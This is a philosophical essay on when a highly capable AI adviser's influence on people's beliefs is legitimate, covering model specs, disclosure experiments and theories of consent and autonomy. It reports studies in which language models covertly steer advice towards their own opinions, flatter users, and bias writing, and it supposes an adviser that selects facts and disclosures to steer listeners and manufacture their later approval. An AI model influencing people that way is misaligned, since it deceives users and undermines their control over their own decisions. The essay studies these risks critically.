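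A system that can predict its listener would be especially good at the tactful method, since it could identify the loyalty that sustains each belief. Still, Marshall does not recommend silence. The disrespect is a real reason against persuading, but other considerations can outweigh it, and the persuader may owe something afterwards, such as an apology. A listener's informed and rational consent can remove the disrespect altogether. If forced to pick a label, Marshall would choose "pro-persuasion."

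### Why God might stay hidden

Theologians have thought for much longer about a being so knowledgeable and powerful that its open presence might overwhelm people. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant imagined that God and eternity stood constantly before our eyes. He argued that people would then obey the moral law, but mostly out of fear and never out of duty. Human conduct would become mechanical, like a puppet show in which the figures gesture well but have no life. John Hick developed a related idea in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). In Hick's account, God creates people at an "epistemic distance", in a world that can be understood as if there were no God, so that they can come to faith freely.

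Kant's argument doesn't transfer easily to an adviser, because the people he imagined are afraid of punishment and an adviser threatens nobody. Hick's argument fits better, because the verdict of a system that has been right about nearly everything for years could stop a person from thinking further, without any threat or trick. Withholding the verdict would preserve some distance.

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg objected in *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993) that God could make his existence clear without destroying moral freedom. People who are certain that God exists still give in to temptation, just as people who know that smoking kills still smoke. This objection works well for actions but less well for beliefs, because someone who knows that an adviser is almost never wrong cannot easily go on believing that it is wrong this time.

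That supports withholding a verdict more than it supports withholding information. Hick was a Christian, and in that tradition God leaves room for doubt about his existence but still sent prophets and commandments. An adviser that told the patient every material risk but kept its recommendation to itself would be doing something similar.

### From silence to withholding an opinion

An adviser can therefore abstain to different degrees, and each leaves the adviser some influence. The table shows how each degree applies to the patient, assuming that the adviser thinks she should have the operation.

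| What the adviser does | How it can still affect her decision |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | She may never learn a decisive fact, and others can fill the gap |
| Declines the subject and refers her elsewhere | It chooses whom she hears from |
| Answers only the factual questions she asks | She may not know what to ask |
| Sets out the considerations but gives no verdict | It chooses the facts, their order and the wording |
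| Gives its verdict only if she asks | She may defer to it |

AI developers have moved between these positions. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" in 2024 (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). A later version came close to rejecting premise 5 outright. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, quotes two of its rules. One prohibits steering users in pursuit of an agenda, and counts both selective emphasis and "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as steering. Under the other, refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

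That last rule goes too far, because a refusal may favour the status quo even if nobody chose it for that reason. The rule is still sound advice for a company, since its users cannot see why its model declined to answer.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and made human agency one of its five central values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which a model cannot do by saying nothing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage saying that if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility that they will regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they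 have already made.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more weight on reticence. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), call for caution about sharing personal opinions on political topics still under debate. If a user asks for the case for a position, Claude should give the best case that the position's defenders would make and finish with the opposing views.

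So both companies reject silence about the subject, and both want their models to inform people without pushing them. They differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI warns its models against evasion and Anthropic warns against volunteering a verdict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists OpenAI's rule about taking an objective point of view as "user-level", which means a user can explicitly override it. This partly addresses Tsai's concern, because the user can decide how much the model holds back.

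The models vary more than the rules do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions and least on public policy. On policy, Anthropic's Sonnet and Meta's Muse reached no verdict in about 88 percent of replies, and no other model did so in more than a quarter. Muse had strong views on policy but stated none of them as its own in 282 replies. GPT and Qwen tended to go along with the user's political position, which reinforced the user's views instead of pushing their own. The essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* predicts that models will be unable to keep refusing to take sides, because refusals are unhelpful and unpopular. The figures for Sonnet and Muse suggest that withholding a verdict, at least, is commercially possible.

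A model can withhold its opinion more often from some users than from others, whether or not anyone designed it to. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked models about abortion while varying the user's politics. Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral declined more often when the user was conservative. No single user could detect these differences from their own conversation.

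People seldom ask for the opinions that these rules require models to withhold. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About one in 200 of Claude's American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Most users in the election conversations wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. A model that never gives an opinion still has to choose which information to give them.

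## Whether the listener would accept the influence knowing its methods and aims

One way to limit what an adviser says is to allow only choices it could explain to the listener. Suppose the adviser told the patient that it had quoted the survival rate because it predicted this would make her agree to the operation. She would probably feel tricked, and might ask for the death rate before deciding. An adviser that gave every patient both figures could describe its method without losing any influence.

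Counterfactual endorsement turns this idea into a test. An influence is legitimate only if, supposing the listener knew its methods and aims:

1. the listener would accept being influenced in this way, and
2. the influence would still work.

The words "only if" mean that an influence failing either clause is illegitimate, but one passing both may still be wrong for other reasons.

An influence can satisfy one clause and fail the other. A nurse asks a nervous man about his holiday while she inserts a needle. He would be glad of the distraction, but it would work less well if she explained it first, so it passes on acceptance and fails on effectiveness. The reverse may happen when a mother tells her son how lonely she will be if he takes a job abroad. He stays even though he knows exactly what she is doing and resents it.

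Effectiveness is also a matter of degree. Let b₀ be the listener's confidence in a claim beforehand, b_m their confidence after a message, and b_d their confidence after the same message with a disclosure. The share of the influence that survives disclosure is

S = (b_d − b₀) / (b_m − b₀)

If a message raises someone's confidence from 40 to 70 percent, but only to 55 percent when they know why the adviser chose it, S is 0.5 because half of the increase remains. The test does not set a minimum value for S.

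### Publicity, from Kant to Claude's constitution

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds two ideas in Kant's discussion. His general statement suggests that a maxim fails if a rational public would reject it. His examples are plans that would fail if announced. If a large state declared that it would absorb its small neighbours, for instance, it would drive them to unite.

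The entry gives a counterexample to the second idea. Police who announce the date of a raid on the local mafia will find nobody there, but keeping the date secret does not make the raid unjust. Part of the answer is that Kant was testing principles, and the police can openly say that they carry out raids without warning. The nurse can likewise tell patients on arrival that the staff chat to take people's minds off needles. For an adviser, the test therefore works better on general policies than on single messages, but the policy must be specific, because "I present facts helpfully" would cover almost anything.

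A more serious difficulty is that the effectiveness clause gets easier to satisfy as the capability gap between persuader and listener grows. Kant allows a ruler with irresistible power to announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement does nothing to weaken him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to follow that the stronger the despot, the more of his maxims pass. Similarly, a superhuman persuader satisfies the clause if it is so skilled that people come to believe it even when they know precisely what it is doing. The test then depends mostly on whether the listener would accept the influence.

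John Rawls held that principles of justice must still work when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. *Publicity in morality* (2010) notes that Rawls credited Kant, by way of Kurt Baier, with the idea that moral rules must be fit for public acknowledgement. When an adviser has millions of listeners, it matters whether they know how it influences others as well as themselves. Someone who learns that it stressed a policy's advantages when talking to them may not mind much until they learn that it stressed the drawbacks when talking to their neighbour.

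The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed with this line of thought, arguing that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. An adviser that followed Sidgwick might steer patients towards good outcomes and hide this policy from them for their own good. But Sidgwick was asking what produces the most happiness, and a policy could maximize happiness while taking people's decisions away from them.

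Anthropic included a version of the test in Claude's constitution. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects the person to be upset on learning of it, that is "a red flag for manipulation". This is weaker than counterfactual endorsement, because a red flag is a reason to reconsider but not necessarily to stop. The constitution also defines deception partly by consent, as trying to create false beliefs that people have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening.

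Whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing its influence is a less reliable warning sign than whether the person would be upset to learn of it, because training shapes Claude's comfort. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. If training left a system without shame, it would be comfortable disclosing anything. A system that predicts people well should be good at judging whether the person would be upset.

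### Order, tone, placebos and a well-chosen argument

Suppose the adviser in the job example lists ten true facts and puts the salary first because it knows that this listener tends to settle on whatever she hears first. If it explained this, she would have good reason to object, and she could reread the list from the bottom. She would therefore not accept the influence, and it would probably stop working once she knew about it. By contrast, an adviser that starts with what most people ask about can freely say so.

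Listeners would often accept a comforting tone even if they knew its purpose. In an example from the constitution, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but Claude can point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. Most owners would accept this even if they knew that Claude had chosen the words to console them, and much of the comfort would remain. They would not accept the same words if they knew that Claude's aim was to stop them from asking whether the vet had been negligent.

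A placebo does not clearly fail this test, because some of its influence can survive when patients know that it is inert. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier meta-analyses in which openly disclosed placebos helped, mainly among patients and mainly on self-rated outcomes. One of these found that such placebos did better than no treatment but no better than the usual treatment. In a trial reported in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, an openly inert injection reduced pain by 0.61 points more than usual care on a 0-to-10 scale, although the effect was not significant over the whole follow-up period. Only an experiment can show how much of a placebo's influence survives disclosure.

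The hardest case is a sound argument that the adviser picked from thousands because it would work on this particular person. If the argument is a proof, disclosing how it was picked changes nothing. On a contested question, whether the listener would accept the influence depends on what the adviser discloses. "I chose the argument you would find clearest" and "I could have convinced you of the opposite just as easily" could both be true of the same message, and a listener might happily accept the first but object to the second.

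### How much the listener has to understand

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a list of reasons why influence may be unethical, distinguishes secrecy about intent from secrecy about means. For example, people may know that a social media site is designed to keep them scrolling without knowing that it does so partly by recommending posts that are more and more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. A superhuman adviser could probably state its aim in a sentence, but its means might include a calculation with billions of steps, which nobody would understand even if it were published.

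Listeners may not need to understand the adviser's calculation. Patients consent to a general anaesthetic without understanding how it acts on the brain, because they know what it will do to them and what the risks are. An adviser could similarly disclose what it wants the listener to conclude, what it left out, and what it predicts they would have decided if it had said something else. The patient can understand a prediction that she would have refused after hearing the death rate, however complicated the calculation behind it. But she cannot check the prediction, so she has to trust the adviser's account of its own influence.

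### The disclosure is another message

An adviser that can predict the effect of each message can also predict the effect of each disclosure about its methods and aims. It could honestly tell the job-seeker that it ordered the facts to make them easy to follow, or that it ordered them so that she would accept the offer. If both are true but only the first disclosure would lead her to accept, an adviser that wants her to accept will choose the first. Explaining how it chose what to disclose doesn't help, because it can choose the wording of that explanation for its effect too.

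Open placebos show how this can happen without dishonesty. Fendel and colleagues explain that researchers usually tell participants that the pill is inert, but also that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically and that taking the pills faithfully is important. Some evidence suggests that the treatment works better with this speech than without it, which would make the disclosure part of the treatment.

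### A listener who understood would be a different listener

In 1978, Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining something by what would happen under some condition while ignoring the changes the condition itself would cause. For example, someone might define a person as awake if they would answer "yes" when asked whether they were awake. This definition counts some sleepers as awake, because the question would wake them.

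Counterfactual endorsement faces the same objection. The survival rate persuades the patient partly because she doesn't convert it into a death rate. If she learned enough psychology and statistics to fully understand why the wording affects her, she might start converting it. Her reaction would then show how the wording affects a better-informed patient, not the one the adviser is talking to.

The effectiveness clause can even rule out harmless help. A doctor might compare a kidney to a coffee filter to help a patient understand what dialysis does. A patient who understood exactly why the doctor chose the comparison, and where it is inaccurate, would know too much about kidneys to learn anything from it. The comparison would no longer work, even though the doctor did nothing wrong by using it.

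One way to fix the test is to ask what the better-informed version of the listener would accept on behalf of the actual listener. This keeps the acceptance clause but makes the effectiveness clause pointless, because it no longer matters whether the influence would work on the informed version. It also moves the test closer to the philosopher Christian Tarsney's standard, which depends on what the listener would conclude with more information and time to think. A simpler fix is to keep the disclosure short. Telling the patient that the adviser wants her to agree changes her far less than teaching her how the adviser predicts people, and researchers can observe how real people respond to a disclosure that short.

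### What labels and disclosures do to persuasion

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does very little to make it less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

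In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that disclosing the aim had a much larger effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier research had found people easy to persuade on them. They varied only what participants read about the chatbot, which behaved the same way towards everyone.

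| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label and banner identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The longer card included the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would defend. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been ordered not to reveal its goal. People who read the card argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed: at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. That cannot fully explain the label's failure in the earlier American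 experiment, where only 31 percent of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message.

By the formula above, S was 6.3/12.6, or 0.5, so about half the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its aim and instructions. That half may still have been legitimate. Sensible listeners give less weight to facts from a one-sided source, but people may also have discounted good evidence because the card made the campaign sound sinister. The experiment can't separate these reactions, or show whether learning of the aim, the method or the order to conceal it caused the drop.

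Telling people how they are being persuaded may not protect them from it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with between 432 and 669 participants, in which people saw political ads that did or did not match their personality. Some of the matched ads came with a pop-up, which in its later version warned that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". People rated the matched ads as more persuasive, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The experiments did not measure whether the ads changed people's minds. Still, the result suggests that people might be persuaded by an argument even after learning that an adviser had picked it to suit them.

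### Accepting influence that does harm

People sometimes want influence that is bad for them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) observe that many customers willingly submit to persuasion in coaching and weight-loss programmes, and give the example of a fitness coach who shames clients about their bodies. A client could fully understand the coach's method, ask for it and still lose confidence. Flattery is a more common case. Users tend to prefer AI systems that agree with them, but earlier experiments found that such systems make people less willing to repair relationships after a quarrel.

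Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would reduce the influence of sycophantic AI in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

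The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and people rated it as less objective. But they felt just as understood by it and were no more inclined to apologise or make amends. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, since the warnings could have reduced this belief by slightly more than 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

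Judged by the effectiveness clause alone, these results make the flattering chatbot look more legitimate than the one that argued with facts and evidence. The flatterer seems to have kept most of its influence after a warning, while the other chatbot lost half. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flattering chatbot's banner said only that it "may" agree with people, not that it had instructions to take their side. A franker warning might have worked better. Even so, the clause doesn't distinguish between influence that survives disclosure because it is sound and influence that survives because knowing about it doesn't help people resist it.

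Acceptance does not fully solve the problem either. A person who knowingly chooses a flattering chatbot after a bad day is exercising autonomy, as is someone who knowingly eats too much cake. But if months of flattery have left them unable to tell when they are wrong, their acceptance is partly a product of the influence. People may also accept a method because they have no good alternative. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that informed consent is hard to obtain when no other system is comparably capable. The test sets only a necessary condition, so these cases do not refute it, but a company could not defend its product merely by showing that customers knew what it did and wanted it.

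### Disclosure by an independent party

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This disclosure doesn't reveal the system's aim or methods. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to name their sponsor and explain how they use any personal data for targeting. They also want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because whoever deploys a chatbot can mislead people about its purpose.

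For a superhuman persuader, an independent body would have to write the disclosure as well as check it. It could give listeners a standard form before the conversation starts, so that the persuader could not tailor the wording to each person. The form would state the persuader's aim, how it selects facts and which kinds it tends to leave out.

The auditors could measure the adviser's effects even if they did not understand how it works. Suppose 40 percent of undecided job-seekers accept an offer without advice, 70 percent accept after talking to the adviser, and 50 percent accept after reading the disclosure and talking to the adviser. S is then one third, so most of the adviser's effect depends on people not knowing what it is doing. The auditors could also ask people who had read the disclosure but not yet talked to the adviser whether they would accept its methods. Asking them afterwards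 would be easier, but by then the adviser might have influenced their answers.

In these trials, the adviser should know about the disclosure. The chatbot in the British experiment had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it could not adapt. A superhuman persuader might guess which card a listener had seen from their first reply, then choose arguments that work on people who are already wary.

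Aims would be harder to audit than effects. A developer can hand over the instructions it gave a system, but training may also produce aims that nobody wrote down. Auditors would have to look for these in the system's behaviour, for example by checking whether it changes its wording between patients in ways that lead them to the same decision.

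## Whether the listener's approval afterwards can justify the influence

Auditing a persuader's aims and methods would be difficult. It seems simpler to give listeners time to think, then ask whether they approve of what the adviser did. If a woman who took the job in another city is content a year later with how she came to take it, an outsider who says that the adviser violated her autonomy needs to explain why her approval isn't enough.

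The reflective endorsement test asks whether the actual person approves of the influence on reflection, not whether a wiser version of her would. It follows naturally from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories, which hold that approving of a motive on reflection makes it a person's own. If approval can make the willing addict's craving his own, it should also be able to make a preference that began with an adviser the listener's own.

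### Consent after the fact

Philosophers have used later approval to justify coercion, which is much rougher treatment than persuasion. Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defined paternalism as coercive interference with someone mainly for the sake of their own welfare, and argued that actual consent could justify it, even if the consent came afterwards. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition that, after the interference, the person must explicitly consent, or be disposed to consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information. John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge fits this condition well. A passer-by has no time to warn a man who is about to step onto the bridge, so he grabs him, and the man agrees afterwards that this was right.

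Van De Veer found it mysterious how someone could consent today to give up a right that another person infringed yesterday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or demand compensation. People can adopt that attitude after the event as easily as before it. Chwang distinguishes consent from gratitude, using a case from a later book by Van De Veer in which thugs knock out a traveller, who therefore misses a plane that explodes. The traveller can be glad that they did it and still want to press charges.

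People who say they approve of an adviser may likewise be approving only of the result. A patient who heard only the survival rate may be glad a year later that she had the operation. Her gladness is not consent to the way the adviser worded the risk, just as the traveller's relief is not consent to assault. A hospital that asked patients whether they were happy with their decisions would not find out whether they minded how it had influenced them.

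### A persuader that can produce the approval

Even a listener's consent to the method does little to justify it if the method produced that consent. Alfred Mele gives the standard example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully for years about what matters to her, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann. When she reflects on her new life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers, because she judges it by the values the brainwashers gave her.

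Reflective endorsement does not distinguish Ann from Beth, yet Ann's way of life seems to be her own and Beth's does not. Frankfurt accepted the consequence that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what they then choose to do. He may be right about blame, since Beth would deserve criticism if she later plagiarised a colleague's work. But the dean still took something from her, and the question is whether a superhuman adviser does the same to its listeners. Asking whether Beth also approves of her approval would not help, because the brainwashers could have instilled that approval too.

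If an adviser can predict what a listener will believe after each message, it can probably also predict what the listener will think of the conversation a year later. It could then choose a message that produces both the belief it wants and the listener's later approval, without any brainwashing. Suppose half of all advisers are fair and half steer people, and 80 percent of fairly advised listeners approve afterwards. How strongly a listener's approval indicates a fair adviser depends on what share of steered listeners also approve.

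| Steered listeners who approve | Chance that a listener who approves had a fair adviser |
|---|---|
| 20% (a clumsy salesman) | 80% |
| 60% (a skilled one) | 57% |
| 95% (a superhuman persuader) | 46% |

In the last row, a listener's approval is slight evidence that the adviser steered them. An adviser that steers pleases people more reliably than a fair one, which sometimes has to tell them things they don't want to hear. Complaints would be even more misleading, because four in five dissatisfied listeners would have had a fair adviser.

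### Asking for approval in advance

We could instead ask people for their approval before the persuader has influenced them. Before she was brainwashed, Beth would have refused the dean's offer, and Chwang agrees that an opinion from before brainwashing counts for more than one from after it. But he also points out that a brainwasher could make someone consent beforehand. It is easy to find a time before a salesman had any influence on a customer, but someone who has consulted the same AI assistant every day for years may have no opinion about its influence that the assistant has not already affected.

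People can also go astray by consenting to a series of steps, even when each step is honest. In a thought experiment well known in AI safety, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 percent more like a murderer. He accepts, thinking of the good he could do with the money. The pill leaves him a little less horrified by murder, so he finds it easier to accept a second one.

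Gandhi could try to bind himself by declaring in advance that his later wishes don't count. Dworkin thought such a declaration could be effective. Chwang is less sure, and questions whether a patient's request to die, made when fully rational, permits a doctor to end the patient's life once the patient is mildly senile and wants to live.

Advance consent works best when the listener has already chosen the conclusion. A smoker who hires a coach to talk him out of smoking has made the decision himself, and the coach only helps him keep to it. The job-seeker cannot consent in this way because she doesn't yet know what she wants to conclude. She can ask for help thinking about the move, but this does not authorise the adviser to choose the answer for her.

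### Examining how the attitude arose

A desire passes Christman's 1991 test only if the person neither resisted the way it developed nor would have resisted had they paid attention to that process. The lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the person's reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

Beth seems to fail the test, because she would have resisted the brainwashers if she had noticed them at work. But the result depends on whether we consult Beth as she was before the brainwashing or as she is after it. If someone showed her a recording of the procedure a year later, she might call it the best thing that ever happened to her. In Christman's later work, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on its history. This makes the problem harder to avoid, because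 the person reflecting already has the attitude. Christman does require that nothing distort the reflection, but the result then depends on whether Beth's new values count as a distortion.

A superhuman persuader may leave nothing for the listener to catch. The job-seeker paid attention to the whole conversation, reading five true facts and thinking about them. She might have objected to the selection of those five from thirty, but she can consider it only if somebody discloses it. A persuader that can foresee resistance can also search for a message that she won't resist even after that disclosure. The better it gets at this search, the less we can learn from a lack of resistance.

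### Leaving the power to reflect intact

Perhaps an influence is acceptable if it doesn't interfere with the listener's ability to reflect. Chwang uses a similar idea to distinguish brainwashing, which bypasses a person's rational processes, from the rescue at the bridge, after which the man still uses his own reason to decide whether he minds having been rescued. Chwang doesn't try to say exactly which ways of causing consent are legitimate.

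"Alone" has to mean "unimpaired" here, because otherwise a course in logic would break the rule. With that correction, the rule is a sensible minimum, and an adviser could break it without any trickery. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a study in which an AI tool helped students comment on each other's work. When the researchers took the tool away, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. A person who relies on an adviser for every decision might similarly become worse at judging the adviser.

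But a persuader can control the outcome of reflection without impairing it. Beth reasons as well as she ever did, only from different values. The job-seeker also reasons well, but she has only the adviser's five facts to work with. If she thinks about them for another month, she may only become more certain of the conclusion the adviser picked.

### Who directs the change

A change in a person's values also changes the standard they would use to judge the result, so it is unclear whether the old or the new values should decide if the change was good. The AI researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging the change by the process that produced it. She considers a change legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

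Each of Ammann's three main examples ends with someone loving jazz. Daniel, who once fell asleep at a concert, suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and converts its members with drugs and psychological pressure. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommender system offers and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's falls in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to love jazz and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

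Ammann's criterion separates cases that later approval would treat alike, since all three people may now be delighted with jazz. It also suggests an experiment in which some job-seekers interrupt the adviser halfway through and ask for the case against moving. If the adviser gave them that case but they still accepted the job exactly as often as it had intended, controlling the conversation would have given them no control over the decision.

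The criterion's weakness is that the ability to stop offers little protection against a persuader who knows the listener won't use it. An adviser could let the listener leave at any time but choose a route that this listener will never want to leave. It could plant Daniel's suspicion that jazz was worth exploring and let him do the rest himself. Ammann also accepts as a drawback that the criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out.

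Ammann warns that blocking legitimate change is also wrong. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them would take away part of their freedom, because people shape their lives partly by revising what they care about. An AI system could have this effect without anyone intending it. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only the values George already has, it may never suggest the hobby he would have come to love. Ammann borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures such as grades draw attention away from whatever they fail to capture, until people stop noticing it. An adviser that tried to respect autonomy by never affecting anyone's values could therefore wrong people like George.

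### Changes that nobody notices

People cannot direct or approve of a change they don't notice. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems can cause such changes, which are inauthentic when the person could not, even in principle, become aware of them. Without awareness, the person cannot judge whether a new value fits their most central commitments.

Buijsman and colleagues draw part of their evidence from an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who had help from a writing assistant with a hidden bias for or against social media were more likely to write posts that reflected its bias, and to express similar opinions afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it contradicted it. Buijsman and colleagues worry most about users outside the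 rich Western societies whose values the leading models tend to reflect.

*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarises and replies to two objections that Aboodi made in a 2025 commentary. The first is that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a separate problem. The second is that only certain Western cultures care about inauthenticity and autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues maintain that such shifts can alienate people from their own identity, and that designers of AI systems need to take this into account.

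The strength of Aboodi's first objection depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often impossible to find behind an algorithm that selects content. On those accounts, the objection would not apply to a writing assistant whose bias nobody intended. Klenk's broader definition does not require intention, so it would cover more of these cases.

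Aboodi is right, however, that failing to notice a change does not make it objectionable. People who move to a new city pick up some of their neighbours' values without noticing, and few would call all of those values inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues don't have to call them all inauthentic either, because they require only that the person be able to become aware of the change. But this makes the experiment weaker evidence for their view, because the participants who missed the bias could have learned about it from the researchers and then reconsidered their opinions.

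The second objection is less convincing. Cultures may well differ in how much they value autonomy, but the users Buijsman and colleagues worry about most have a complaint that doesn't depend on valuing it. A community that values deference to elders could object to an AI system that gradually made its young people more individualistic, even if nobody there cared about authenticity.

### Whether approval can be necessary and sufficient

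Influence can be justified without the listener's later approval. The man at the bridge might stay furious with his rescuer, or die before he could give an opinion. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* defends the rescue even if the man condemns it, so long as the rescuer did not know that he would. His protest makes further interference wrong, but not the rescue itself. Similarly, someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because of sound evidence may lose friends over it and wish that nobody had brought the evidence up, but that regret doesn't show that anyone bypassed their reasoning.

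Approval in advance is not necessary either, because people learn much from remarks they never agreed to hear. Such approval can be sufficient in a case like the smoker's, where the listener has chosen the conclusion and nobody manipulated that choice. For open questions, even a combination of tests is not enough. The job-seeker might ask for advice, find nothing to resist in the conversation, reflect on it with a clear head and approve a year later, even though the adviser selected the five facts she heard to get her to accept. Adding conditions to exclude her case would also exclude more harmless influence.

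I don't think a better form of approval would solve this, because a person can have one part of autonomy without the other. David Enoch calls the two parts nonalienation, roughly living in line with one's own values, and sovereignty, having the final say. Beth's approval is good evidence that she is not alienated from her new life, but she had no say in acquiring it. Asking Beth first would have given her a say, but asking the job-seeker first would give her less of one, because she can consent only to what she foresees, and the adviser foresees much more.

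## What the listener would conclude after better reflection

The job-seeker can consent only to what she foresees. Suppose instead that she had a free month, every document about the employer and the city, and nobody hurrying her. What she concluded then could reasonably be called her own view. Philosophers call such thinking idealised reflection. It suggests another standard for advisers, by which influence is legitimate if it moves a person towards what she would conclude under better conditions. An adviser can produce her approval afterwards by choosing its words well, but it can't produce this conclusion that way, because what she would think under those conditions doesn't depend on what the adviser says to her today.

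### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) gives an exact version of the standard. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question or choice when she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given the difficulty of the matter. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, mostly in public records. An AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behavior in that choice "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". It is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs about a question further away from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

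Endorsing a choice here means judging it appropriate for the listener's actual circumstances. For example, a fully briefed patient doesn't need a second opinion, but she may well think that her less informed self should get one.

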